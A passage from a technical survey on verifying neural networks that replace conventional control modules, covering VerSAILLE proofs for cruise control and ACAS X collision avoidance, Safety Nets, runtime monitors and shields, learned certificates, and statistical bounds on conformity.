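| Command from h | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Command from g | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At 45 metres, both modules brake far too gently. After half a second the gap is 35 metres, but the car needs 39 metres to stop, so even full braking comes too late. At 40 metres or less, the car is already outside the invariant, so the envelope's safety proof does not apply.

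### VerSAILLE, step by step

Teuber and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method called VerSAILLE. It uses a safety proof for an envelope to derive the conditions a network must satisfy for the proof to apply to it too.

**Prove the envelope safe.** An engineer describes the controller and the plant as a program in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The claim has the form

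start → [(envelope; plant)*] safe

The star means the loop may run any number of times, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". In the cruise control, the plant is the equations of motion, which run for at most T seconds per pass of the loop, and "safe" means d > 0. The engineer proves the claim with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using an inductive invariant. T limits only the time between decisions, so the result holds for a trip of any length.

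An existing technique, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a monitor formula that relates the current state to the new command. The formula is true only if the envelope could have issued that command in that state. For the cruise control, it reads roughly: "the command is full braking, or it is coasting and the coasting condition holds, or it is another permitted acceleration and the matching condition holds." The formula no longer contains the equations of motion. Engineers can also evaluate it during operation, as a runtime monitor.

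A verifier looks for a state in which the invariant holds and the network's command makes the monitor formula false. This is an ordinary query about a single evaluation of the network, with the invariant as the precondition and the monitor formula as the postcondition. For h or g, a gap of 45 metres at 20 metres per second would be a counterexample.

If the verifier shows that no violation exists, then by a theorem of Teuber and colleagues, the original claim still holds when the network replaces the envelope.

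The proof is by induction on passes through the loop. Before the first pass, the system is in a starting state, which is safe and inside the invariant. Suppose the same is true after n passes. The network's next command then satisfies the monitor formula, so the envelope could have issued it too. The plant therefore moves to a state that the original system could also have reached, which is safe and inside the invariant by the original proof. To formalise replacing the envelope with the network, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a program in the same logic with exactly the same inputs and outputs. In behavioural subtyping terms, the network refines the envelope on every state inside the invariant.

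A network is often reliable only within the range of values it was trained on. VerSAILLE can restrict the query to that range, but the theorem then covers a run only until the system leaves that range.

The search is harder in one respect than the previous section's queries, because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed and existing verifiers accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built N³V, a tool that replaces the curves with straight-line bounds, passes the resulting linear pieces to an ordinary verifier, and checks every suspected counterexample against the exact formula.

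### Cruise-control and airship networks

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs. The tool found unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes in simulation. They trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions with counterexamples, and repeated this once. The tool then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except at gaps below 0.08 and closing speeds of at most 2, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

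An airship example shows why such a proof is worth having even for a network that does well in tests. The network trained for 1.4 million steps to avoid obstacles in gusty wind, then flew for 30,000 steps without a crash. Yet N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The simulator had drawn each gust at random, and the dangerous sequences were so unlikely that they never came up. The envelope's proof has to cover every sequence of permitted gusts, however rare.

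### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

The largest networks in the study belong to the vertical version of ACAS X. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units, or 270 ReLUs in total. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe and checked the networks for intruders in level flight. The check covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft would meet. There is one case for each previous advisory:

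| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
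| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the system's advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switched the advisory to a descent at the same rate. A near collision followed 6 seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

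The number of regions is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is. Each region, which may be tiny, is a set of inputs on which the network reduces to a single linear formula. Violating the envelope also doesn't always lead to a near collision, because the envelope excludes some harmless advisories. The simulated near collision is stronger evidence against the networks than any of the counts.

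The two "safe" verdicts don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which Teuber and colleagues left out, as did Jeannin and colleagues. A network that failed to warn the pilot when it should have could therefore still have passed. Teuber and colleagues proved that the other advisories never lead to a near collision with an intruder in level flight. When they also looked at climbing and descending intruders, a partial search found counterexamples even for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

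Someone who has to approve these networks can still use the results. They show that a network of realistic size can inherit a safety proof that other people wrote years earlier for an abstract envelope, and that six of the eight cases fail.

### When the surrounding software breaks the argument

The theorem is about a model, so its conclusion applies to the real system only if the plant and the software around the network behave as they do in the model. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, encountered this limitation with a network for highway driving. Their invariant requires that the network's car would stop behind the car in front even if the car in front braked as hard as possible and the network's car braked only as hard as it is sure to manage. They proved that a controller that respects the resulting conditions avoids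 collisions on a single lane for a trip of any length.

The supplied network had three actions: brake, idle and accelerate. According to the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up.

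A proof about the network could not have exposed this, because the network's output was the same in both versions. The conventional software that translated the output into an acceleration was different. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with direct control over the brakes, so that the model applied. The new network failed the check, and the counterexamples led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment.

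### The same argument for drug doses

The pattern of a one-step contract and an induction also works outside vehicles. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, study a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their contract for the network f is:

if c ≤ C_safe, then c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe

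Here c is the current concentration, C_safe is the upper limit, and peak(D) is the highest concentration dose D would cause by itself. If the limit were 40 and the current concentration 25, the next dose could add at most 15 at its peak.

Sirman and colleagues use the proof assistant Rocq to carry out the induction on the number of doses. The proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. Otherwise the previous dose could still be raising the concentration when the network decides on the next one, and c would make the room left look larger than it is.

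The exponential functions that describe how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug appear only in the Rocq development. For a particular patient, peak(D) is a constant times D, so the contract is linear and an ordinary verifier can check it. The engineer supplies the patient-specific constants when generating the query. The guarantee covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the contract.

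### Comparing the new system with the old one

These methods need an envelope or some other proof about the plant, and an old module may have neither. If engineers have a formal model of the old code, they can instead compare the complete software before and after the replacement.

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) develops such a method for robots. An engineer uses a neural network to replace a controller that runs in cycles and stores no data, then proves that the new system's outputs never differ from the old system's by more than a constant ε. Attala calls this relation conformance and defines it as refinement with a tolerance. In the case study, a network replaces a classical controller in a two-wheeled Segway robot. The proof uses a neural network verifier for the network and a proof assistant for the rest of the software.

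This extends the imitation guarantee from a single module to the whole software, including modules that react to the controller's output. But it doesn't show that the robot stays upright when its commands are off by ε. For that, we also need to show that the old design could tolerate such an error, as Alsmeier and colleagues did by building a margin into their design.

### Time-bounded reachability

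Reachability analysis works directly on the closed loop and needs no invariant. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a forward analysis, which computes the states the system can reach from its initial states, and a backward analysis, which computes the states that lead to a target set.

A forward analysis takes a set of possible states, bounds the commands that the network can issue in those states, and uses the physics to bound the next states. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

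The sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller returns u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later. An analysis that bounds x and u separately does not account for u's dependence on x. It adds the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

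Newer tools keep track of the connection. *Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, which builds one large graph with a copy of the network and the physics for each time step. It puts linear bounds on the curved functions in the physics, much as verifiers do for ReLUs, and carries the formulas for these bounds through the whole graph. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either a ReLU or the range of a state variable. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools but calls scalability the central obstacle, because existing solvers can't yet handle the networks and physics of realistic applications.

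Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with four earlier closed-loop tools on the cruise control, giving the earlier tools only 0.009% of the states. One took 711 seconds to prove the system safe for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no verdict in any configuration. N³V took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time over the full range of states. The comparison, which predates CLIPPER, is somewhat uneven because N³V started from an envelope that people had already proved safe, while the other tools had to analyse the motion themselves.

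A proof that holds only for a limited time may be enough if the task is short. An encounter between two aircraft lasts about a minute, so the designers may only need a proof that covers the whole encounter. The time limit is more of a drawback for cruise control, which has no natural end point.

Reachability can also help prove an invariant. If a system that starts anywhere in a safe set S is back in S after one step, and stays safe in between, then it stays safe forever. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a network until it meets this condition for an irregularly shaped safe region. The example uses only a simple moving mass and a network with one hidden layer of three units, and training took 625 rounds.

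This works only if the computed sets are accurate near the edge of S. Teuber and colleagues tried to show with a closed-loop tool that their cruise-control network never leaves the invariant. The tool could not represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it. The strip contained the states where the car has barely enough room to stop and a wrong command does the most harm. With one choice of settings, the tool "verified" even the original network, which they knew to be unsafe.

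*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets earlier in the process, to construct an invariant and a control envelope automatically. It then shows that any such envelope satisfies the safety claim in differential dynamic logic for unlimited time. This could remove much of the manual work that VerSAILLE requires before anyone looks at the network.

### Learned certificates

Another way to get an unlimited guarantee is to search for a function that proves it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls such functions certificates. A barrier certificate gives each state a number that is positive in every starting state, zero or negative in every unsafe state, and never goes from positive to zero or below in one step. The states with positive values then form an inductive invariant. The margin in the braking example, d − c²/(2B),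 is a barrier certificate that can be written by hand, but for complicated physics, nobody may know a suitable formula.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles into a desired state. Like stored energy, it is lowest at that state and decreases along every path towards it. A satellite that must end up pointing at its target needs this kind of proof, because a satellite that never turned would still satisfy a barrier certificate. A Lyapunov function therefore covers part of what Liskov and Wing left out when they restricted their definition to safety properties.

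Abate describes how to find certificates by training. A learner fits a neural network to the conditions at sampled states. A solver then searches all states for a violation, and the learner adds any counterexample to its samples. Once the solver proves that there are no violations, the certificate is valid everywhere, regardless of how the learner found it. The same loop can train a controller and its certificate together. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) applies this to a plant with unknown equations. It fits a model to recorded data, then trains and verifies the controller and a Lyapunov function on that model. The guarantee therefore also depends on how well the model matches the real plant.

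Size has been the main difficulty. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues knew of no comparable work with unlimited guarantees for networks of more than 30 units. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a certificate for a drone model with ten state variables in under ten minutes. They included the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that training favours networks the verifier can certify. Their final check needs 1,024 matrix calculations, whereas a naive version would need more than 10³⁰.

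The drone's certificate proves contraction, meaning that paths from two nearby starting points move closer together over time. It holds only while both paths stay in the verified region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues note that their definition does not require paths to stay there. To guarantee that the drone never hits anything, an engineer would still have to show that it cannot leave the region.

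A certificate trained together with one controller applies only to that controller, which is a practical disadvantage when replacing a module. After retraining the controller, the engineer has to check the certificate again and may need to find a new one. An envelope's proof remains valid after retraining, so the engineer only has to rerun the query about the network.

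## What to do where the network fails the check

Six of the eight collision avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues checked violated the envelope. An engineer with such a result can retrain the network on the counterexamples, use it only where it conforms, or wrap it in code that catches its errors. If the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample, only the last two options remain, because there is nothing new to train on.

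### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining follows the same loop of training and checking as the search for a certificate. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, note that this loop may reach a time limit without a proof. Weights that repair one region can break another, so success isn't guaranteed and every round needs a complete check. Two rounds were enough for the cruise-control network. The tool N³V helps with retraining because it can list all regions that contain counterexamples.

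Another method attaches a correction step that changes the network's output whenever it violates a required property. According to *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), this guarantees that all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy whichever of the ten properties apply to them. It works only if, for every input, some output satisfies all the properties that apply to that input. The guarantee comes from the correction step, so the method is already a form of wrapping.

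### Restricting the region of use

Suppose continued training has lowered the constant term of the braking network g from 1 to 0.89, and a clip keeps its output between 0 and 1. The network then returns slightly less than 0.5 between 19.5 and 20 metres, where the contract requires at least 0.5. An engineer might exclude that half-metre and approve the network for all other gaps:

- requires: 0 ≤ d ≤ 19.5 or 20 < d ≤ 100
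- ensures: 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, and b ≥ 0.5 whenever d ≤ 20

The network satisfies this contract, but the contract's stronger precondition excludes a gap of 19.8 metres. That breaks the precondition rule, however small the excluded region is.

The restriction does no harm if other code handles the excluded gaps. For example, the software could call h between 19.5 and 20 metres, where h returns at least 0.6, and the network everywhere else. If the network conforms in a region R and the other code conforms in a region F, the combination conforms as long as

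old precondition ⇒ the input is in R or in F

An engineer can also leave inputs uncovered after proving that they never occur, as VerSAILLE does with states outside the envelope's invariant. But the proof applies to only one closed loop. The network is safe in that loop but is not a behavioural subtype of the old module, and another system that respects the old precondition might still call the network with an uncovered input.

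### Safety Nets

For ACAS Xu, a piece of the old table can cover the excluded inputs. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced this design, called a Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built a version in 2026 that works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the network on every grid state in the table.
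2. Wherever the network's advisory differs from the table's, store the state with the table's advisory.
3. In flight, round the measured state to the nearest grid state.
4. Look for that state in the store. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

The assembly gives the table's advisory in every grid state, because the network already agrees with the table in any state missing from the store. This holds for any network, but a worse one makes the store larger, and one that was always wrong would need the whole table. The comparison has to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft, since a rounding difference could change the network's advisory where two advisories are almost tied.

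Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They tried 120 designs, with 2 to 7 hidden layers of 25 to 200 units, three activation functions and two output formats, and trained each design five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. ReLU did better than two newer alternatives. Networks trained only to pick the right advisory usually left far fewer errors than networks trained to reproduce all the costs. The final versions came out as follows (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

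| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid states in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X needs. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller, and the vertical one is about 18 times smaller.

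This comparison overstates the networks' advantage. The 4,096 MiB figure is for a full-size system, while HCAS, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at a single value. The Safety Nets also store only advisories, not costs. A plain array with one byte per grid state would hold the same advisories in about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and they warn that none of their sizes predict those of a production system. The study shows that the construction works, but not yet that it saves memory. The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues match the operational tables exactly without any network.

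### Grid points and continuous boxes

The 2026 study compares the network and the table at individual grid states. The 2021 study also covered the space between them. Damour and colleagues cut the state space into boxes with grid states at the corners, then used verifiers to check that

advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives in the box

They put every box that failed, or that the verifiers could not settle, into the store.

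The full state space has about 37 billion such boxes. Damour and colleagues therefore fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same height (τ = 0), which left 304,000 boxes. A fast but incomplete verifier took about 15 minutes for each network design, and slower, complete ones took another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it left undecided. The networks in the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states. These designs took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, with less than 0.2 megabytes for the store.

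A network can pass either check and fail the other. If the table gives only left turns at the corners of a box, a network can match it at every corner and still return "strong right" in the middle. The grid comparison would miss this error, and the box check would find it. If the table instead gives "weak left" at one corner and "strong left" at another, and the network returns "strong left" at both, the grid comparison reports an error. The box check accepts the network's output because the table gives "strong left" at one of the corners. The table gives only one advisory in 87% of the boxes, so this second case can happen only in the other 13%.

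Rounding each input to the nearest grid point makes the grid comparison sufficient, because the network never receives a state between grid points. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposed this for ACAS Xu in place of specialised verifiers. If the contract requires the advisory for the nearest grid state, the rounded assembly meets it exactly. However, Christensen and colleagues note that the original implementations interpolate the costs between grid states. If the contract is the behaviour of that software, a Safety Net may still break it between grid points.

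### Runtime monitors with a fallback

A Safety Net requires a table of correct answers. The braking contract provides none, but it does make it possible to check whether a given command is acceptable. This is enough for a runtime monitor, which checks each command during operation and replaces it if it fails:

w(d) = g(d) if g(d) satisfies the contract at gap d, and h(d) otherwise

The assembly w meets the braking contract whatever g returns, because h meets it too, so nobody has to verify the network. The test must be written to accept good commands rather than reject bad ones, because a faulty calculation can produce the floating-point value "not a number". Any less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false, so a test that rejects commands when "b < 0 or b > 1" would let it through.

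*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change its items, then quickly checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore sorts correctly even if any other program, or a person, replaces the fast one.

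Sha notes that a controller's command is often harder to judge than a sorted list. His Simplex architecture therefore checks the state the command would lead to, and lets the complex controller proceed if the simple, verified controller could still keep the system stable from there. Boeing's 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight controller was new, while its secondary one uses 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should always stay within the range of states the secondary controller can handle.

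### Looking ahead

A legal command can leave no legal command at the next call, so checking each command separately against the contract is not enough. Suppose the braking contract also limits each change of command to 0.1, and the gap changes by at most 5 metres between calls. At 24 metres, the network keeps the command at 0, which is legal. At the next call the gap is 19 metres, and the contract requires a command of at least 0.5. The limit on changes allows at most 0.1, so the monitor has no legal command left.

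The monitor can avoid this trap if an engineer works backwards from 20 metres. A car at 25 metres may be at 20 metres by the next call, so its command must already be at least 0.4, and so on:

| Gap d (m) | d ≤ 20 | 20 < d ≤ 25 | 25 < d ≤ 30 | 30 < d ≤ 35 | 35 < d ≤ 40 | d > 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest safe command | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

If every command respects these minimums, the controller can always legally keep its last command or, if that is now too low, raise it to the new minimum, which is never more than 0.1 higher. This rule can serve as the fallback. The old module, h, cannot, because it obeys the limit when it runs alone but may break it when it takes over from another controller. For example, if the original g has just returned 0.5 at 100 metres and the monitor then switches to h, the command drops to 0 at once.

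*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) automates this backward calculation. It treats control as a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the controller chooses the next action. An algorithm finds all states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting monitor, called a shield, permits only actions that keep the system in this set. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and an opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield keeps the valve closed above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

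A shield can give the network a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards. Checking afterwards suits a finished network because the network needs no changes. ModelPlex monitors also check afterwards. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a monitor that sits between the controller and the actuator and can replace a command with a safe fallback.

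### Conditions for a sound wrapper

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a wrong command does no damage if the software discards it before it reaches the actuators, so any veto has to come before then. Sha adds that the fallback has to run on time and that faults in the complex component must not corrupt it. If the network's code could overwrite the monitor's memory, the proof about the monitor would no longer guarantee its behaviour.

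The fallback must also be safe in every state where it can take over. For the cruise control, h would be a poor choice because it can brake more gently than the envelope allows. A module that met its old contract for years may therefore be unable to guarantee that the closed loop is safe. Full braking is a valid fallback, provided the monitor switches to it while the car still has room to stop.

Any monitor that looks ahead relies on a model of the physical system, and its guarantee holds only while the system behaves as modelled. The water tank's shield, for example, offers no protection if 3 litres flow in per second. A second monitor can compare the observed motion with the model, but it detects a mismatch only after the physical effect has occurred. For their highway network, Prebet and colleagues used a shield that is meant to act only while the observed behaviour matches the model.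 In early experiments, the simulator diverged from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. They relaxed the comparison and checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. This kept the shield on, but its proof no longer fully applied to the simulated car.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Some learned controllers come with a learned barrier certificate that is too large to verify in advance. Henzinger and colleagues check such certificates while the system runs. At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. It checks the certificate's conditions only if this region includes an unsafe state, and only at states in the region that are near the boundary of the certified set. The monitor needs a model of the physics and the limits of the control inputs, but not the controller's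 code.

The system keeps moving during the check, so the check must allow for that delay. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds. One ε allows for the time the check takes, and the other allows for the wait for the next result. With ε = 0.1 and h = 2, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish in less than 0.1 seconds.

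Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 units, verification in advance had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations of this certificate's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. Even with the longer lookahead, it took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. That is well below the control interval, but the soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time. Near the boundary of the certified set, the monitor has more to check, and the fail-safe may come too late.

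### The assembly and the network inside it

In all these designs, the behavioural subtype is the whole system, made up of the network, its fallback, and its monitor or store. This system can keep the old module's contract as its specification, and it satisfies that contract whatever the network returns. The network alone breaks the contract for at least one legal input, so it is not a behavioural subtype, even if that input is rare.

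An engineer who finds that the monitor hasn't intervened for a year might want to remove it to save computing time. The network would then need its own proof, because a year without interventions shows only that the failing inputs did not come up. It would also need one if someone copied it into another product without the monitor. While the monitor is in place, engineers can retrain the network as often as they like without a new proof, since the monitor checks every version's commands.

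Training a network behind a shield makes the shield more necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that if the training algorithm gives an unsafe action the reward for the safe action that the shield substituted, the network has no reason to avoid the unsafe one. Even if the algorithm punishes unsafe proposals, the final policy may still make some, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Whether the network is still worth having

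A wrapped network usually needs the old module, or something like it, as a fallback. That leaves a network, a monitor and a fallback to maintain instead of one module, which largely defeats the purpose if the aim was to save memory or retire old code. A Safety Net keeps only part of the table, but the plain-array comparison shows how easily the remaining saving can disappear.

The case for wrapping is stronger if the network performs better. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. In the braking example, the original g can stop the car from a higher speed than h can. A monitor that rejects only illegal commands would preserve all of this advantage.

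The fallback can also be simpler than the old module. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that it need not match the learned controller's abilities, only keep the system safe or make it safe again. Emergency braking or hovering may be enough. Behavioural subtyping is stricter, because the fallback must meet the whole old contract while it is in control. If that contract required the brakes to be off after 30 calls with a gap above 50 metres, a fallback that always braked fully would be safe but would break the contract. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar limitation in existing runtime filters for vehicles, which focus on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not on whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

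The benefit also depends on how often the network is in control. A conservative monitor may switch to the fallback so often that the system performs little better than the fallback alone. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier variant that reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one. Engineers can count the switches in simulation before they commit to maintaining both controllers.

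## When conformity can only be estimated

Some replacements are too large for a verifier, or take inputs that nobody can describe exactly. A driving policy may receive camera images with a hundred thousand pixels. A language model that replaces an airline's coded module for cancellations has billions of weights and reads whatever the customer types. Zheng and colleagues argue that applying formal verification directly to such models raises severe problems of scale and specification. An engineer can still run the replacement many times, check each run against the contract and count the failures.

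### From failure counts to a probability

The Liskov-Wing rules apply to every legal call, but testing checks only a sample of those calls. Good test results therefore support a weaker claim, such as that the module conforms with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

If a module fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance that 3,000 independent trials all succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. To lower it to 1 in 1,000 again, the engineer would need about 4,700 trials in total with no second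 failure.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the general formula. After N runs with k failures, the probability that a new run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Each run is a complete one from a randomly chosen starting state, and it fails if the system is unsafe at any moment. For N = 3,000 and k = 0, 95% of the distribution lies above 0.999, which agrees with the calculation by hand.

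Counting failed runs is better than counting failed calls, because the same failure rate per call can produce very different numbers of failed runs. Suppose a controller fails on average once in 10,000 calls, and each run has 10,000 calls, which take less than 17 minutes at ten calls per second. If the calls fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a run is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But successive calls in a closed loop are rarely independent. If every call fails in one run out of 10,000 and none fails in the others, only one run in 10,000 goes wrong. If exactly one call fails in each run, every run goes wrong.

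### Several uncertain components

The probability that at least one of several components fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. If three modules each fail in at most 1% of runs, all three work in at least 97% of runs, however their failures are related. The bound becomes useless once the sum reaches 100%, as it does for four modules that each work in 75% of runs. If those four modules failed independently, all of them would work in 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of runs.

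*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption on pairs of language models, with one model passing its work to the other. In 18,000 tasks scored by fixed rules, two copies of the same model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second role weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from another vendor made no significant further difference.

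This matters most when one component is meant to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the reviewer would catch only about 5% of the writer's failures. An engineer who replaces a hand-written checker with a copy of the model it checks could lose most of this protection, even if the new checker's failure rate is no higher.

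### How installation changes the inputs

An estimate of conformity depends on how often each input occurs, unlike a proof that covers all legal inputs. In a closed loop, installing a new controller can change those frequencies.

The braking network with the constant term 0.89 breaks the contract only between 19.5 and 20 metres. A car approaches an obstacle from 100 metres at 12 metres per second, and the controller runs 100 times per second. With the hand-written h in control, the car crosses that half-metre at about 7.2 metres per second, so the controller is called about 7 times. The network brakes earlier, so the car crosses at about 2.6 metres per second and the controller is called about 19 times. An engineer who tests the network on gaps recorded with h in control would underestimate violations per approach by a factor of almost three.

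The change can also lead to inputs that no test included. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that when later observations depend on earlier actions, the data are not independent samples from one distribution, as statistical methods usually assume. A network that learns to copy an expert is trained only on states that the expert reached. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a small error can take a robot into an unfamiliar state, where it makes further errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some systems, the error grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the system and the expert are both stable.

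Language models have a similar problem because their inputs include their own earlier outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model makes more errors when its history contains earlier errors. Showing the model only the most recent steps helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older steps.

People may also react to the new controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car that must keep clear of a pedestrian in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Engineers can use recorded walks to calculate a radius, say 2 metres, so that the pedestrian stays within that distance of the predicted path with a chosen probability. If the car then plans a faster route around this zone, the pedestrian may behave differently, and that probability is then no longer guaranteed. *Who Moved My Distribution?*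 (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the system's own controller causes the change.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by changing the controller in stages. They start with a radius large enough for the first controller, drive with that controller, and recalculate the radius from the new recordings. Before switching to the next controller, they add a margin proportional to the difference between the two controllers' commands. The guarantee then holds at every stage, but calculating the margin requires a limit on how strongly a pedestrian can react to the car. Replacing a hand-written module with a network all at once may also change the commands so much that the margin is too wide to be useful.

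A more direct solution is to test the new controller in the loop where it will operate. The result applies to the controller and its surroundings together, so the engineer has to repeat the tests if someone changes the route planner or installs the controller in another car.

### Combining proofs and tests in ScenicProver

Engineers can often prove some parts of a system correct but can only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs and test results into one bound.

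The tool applies contracts to traces, which are records of simulated runs that list the state of the system and its environment at every time step. A contract's assumption and guarantee both refer to the whole trace. A guarantee might be "whenever the car ahead is too close, the next command is full braking". A program chooses the weather, the positions of the cars and other conditions at random, so a random trace satisfies each contract with some probability.

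The tool accepts three kinds of evidence for a lower bound p on this probability:

- **Tests.** The tool runs a fixed number of simulations and calculates p from the number that satisfy the contract, with a standard method that gives the same bounds as the Beta formula.
- **Proofs.** If the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof that every trace satisfies the contract, p is 1.
- **Assumptions.** The user enters a value of p and a confidence level, for instance from a manufacturer's data sheet.

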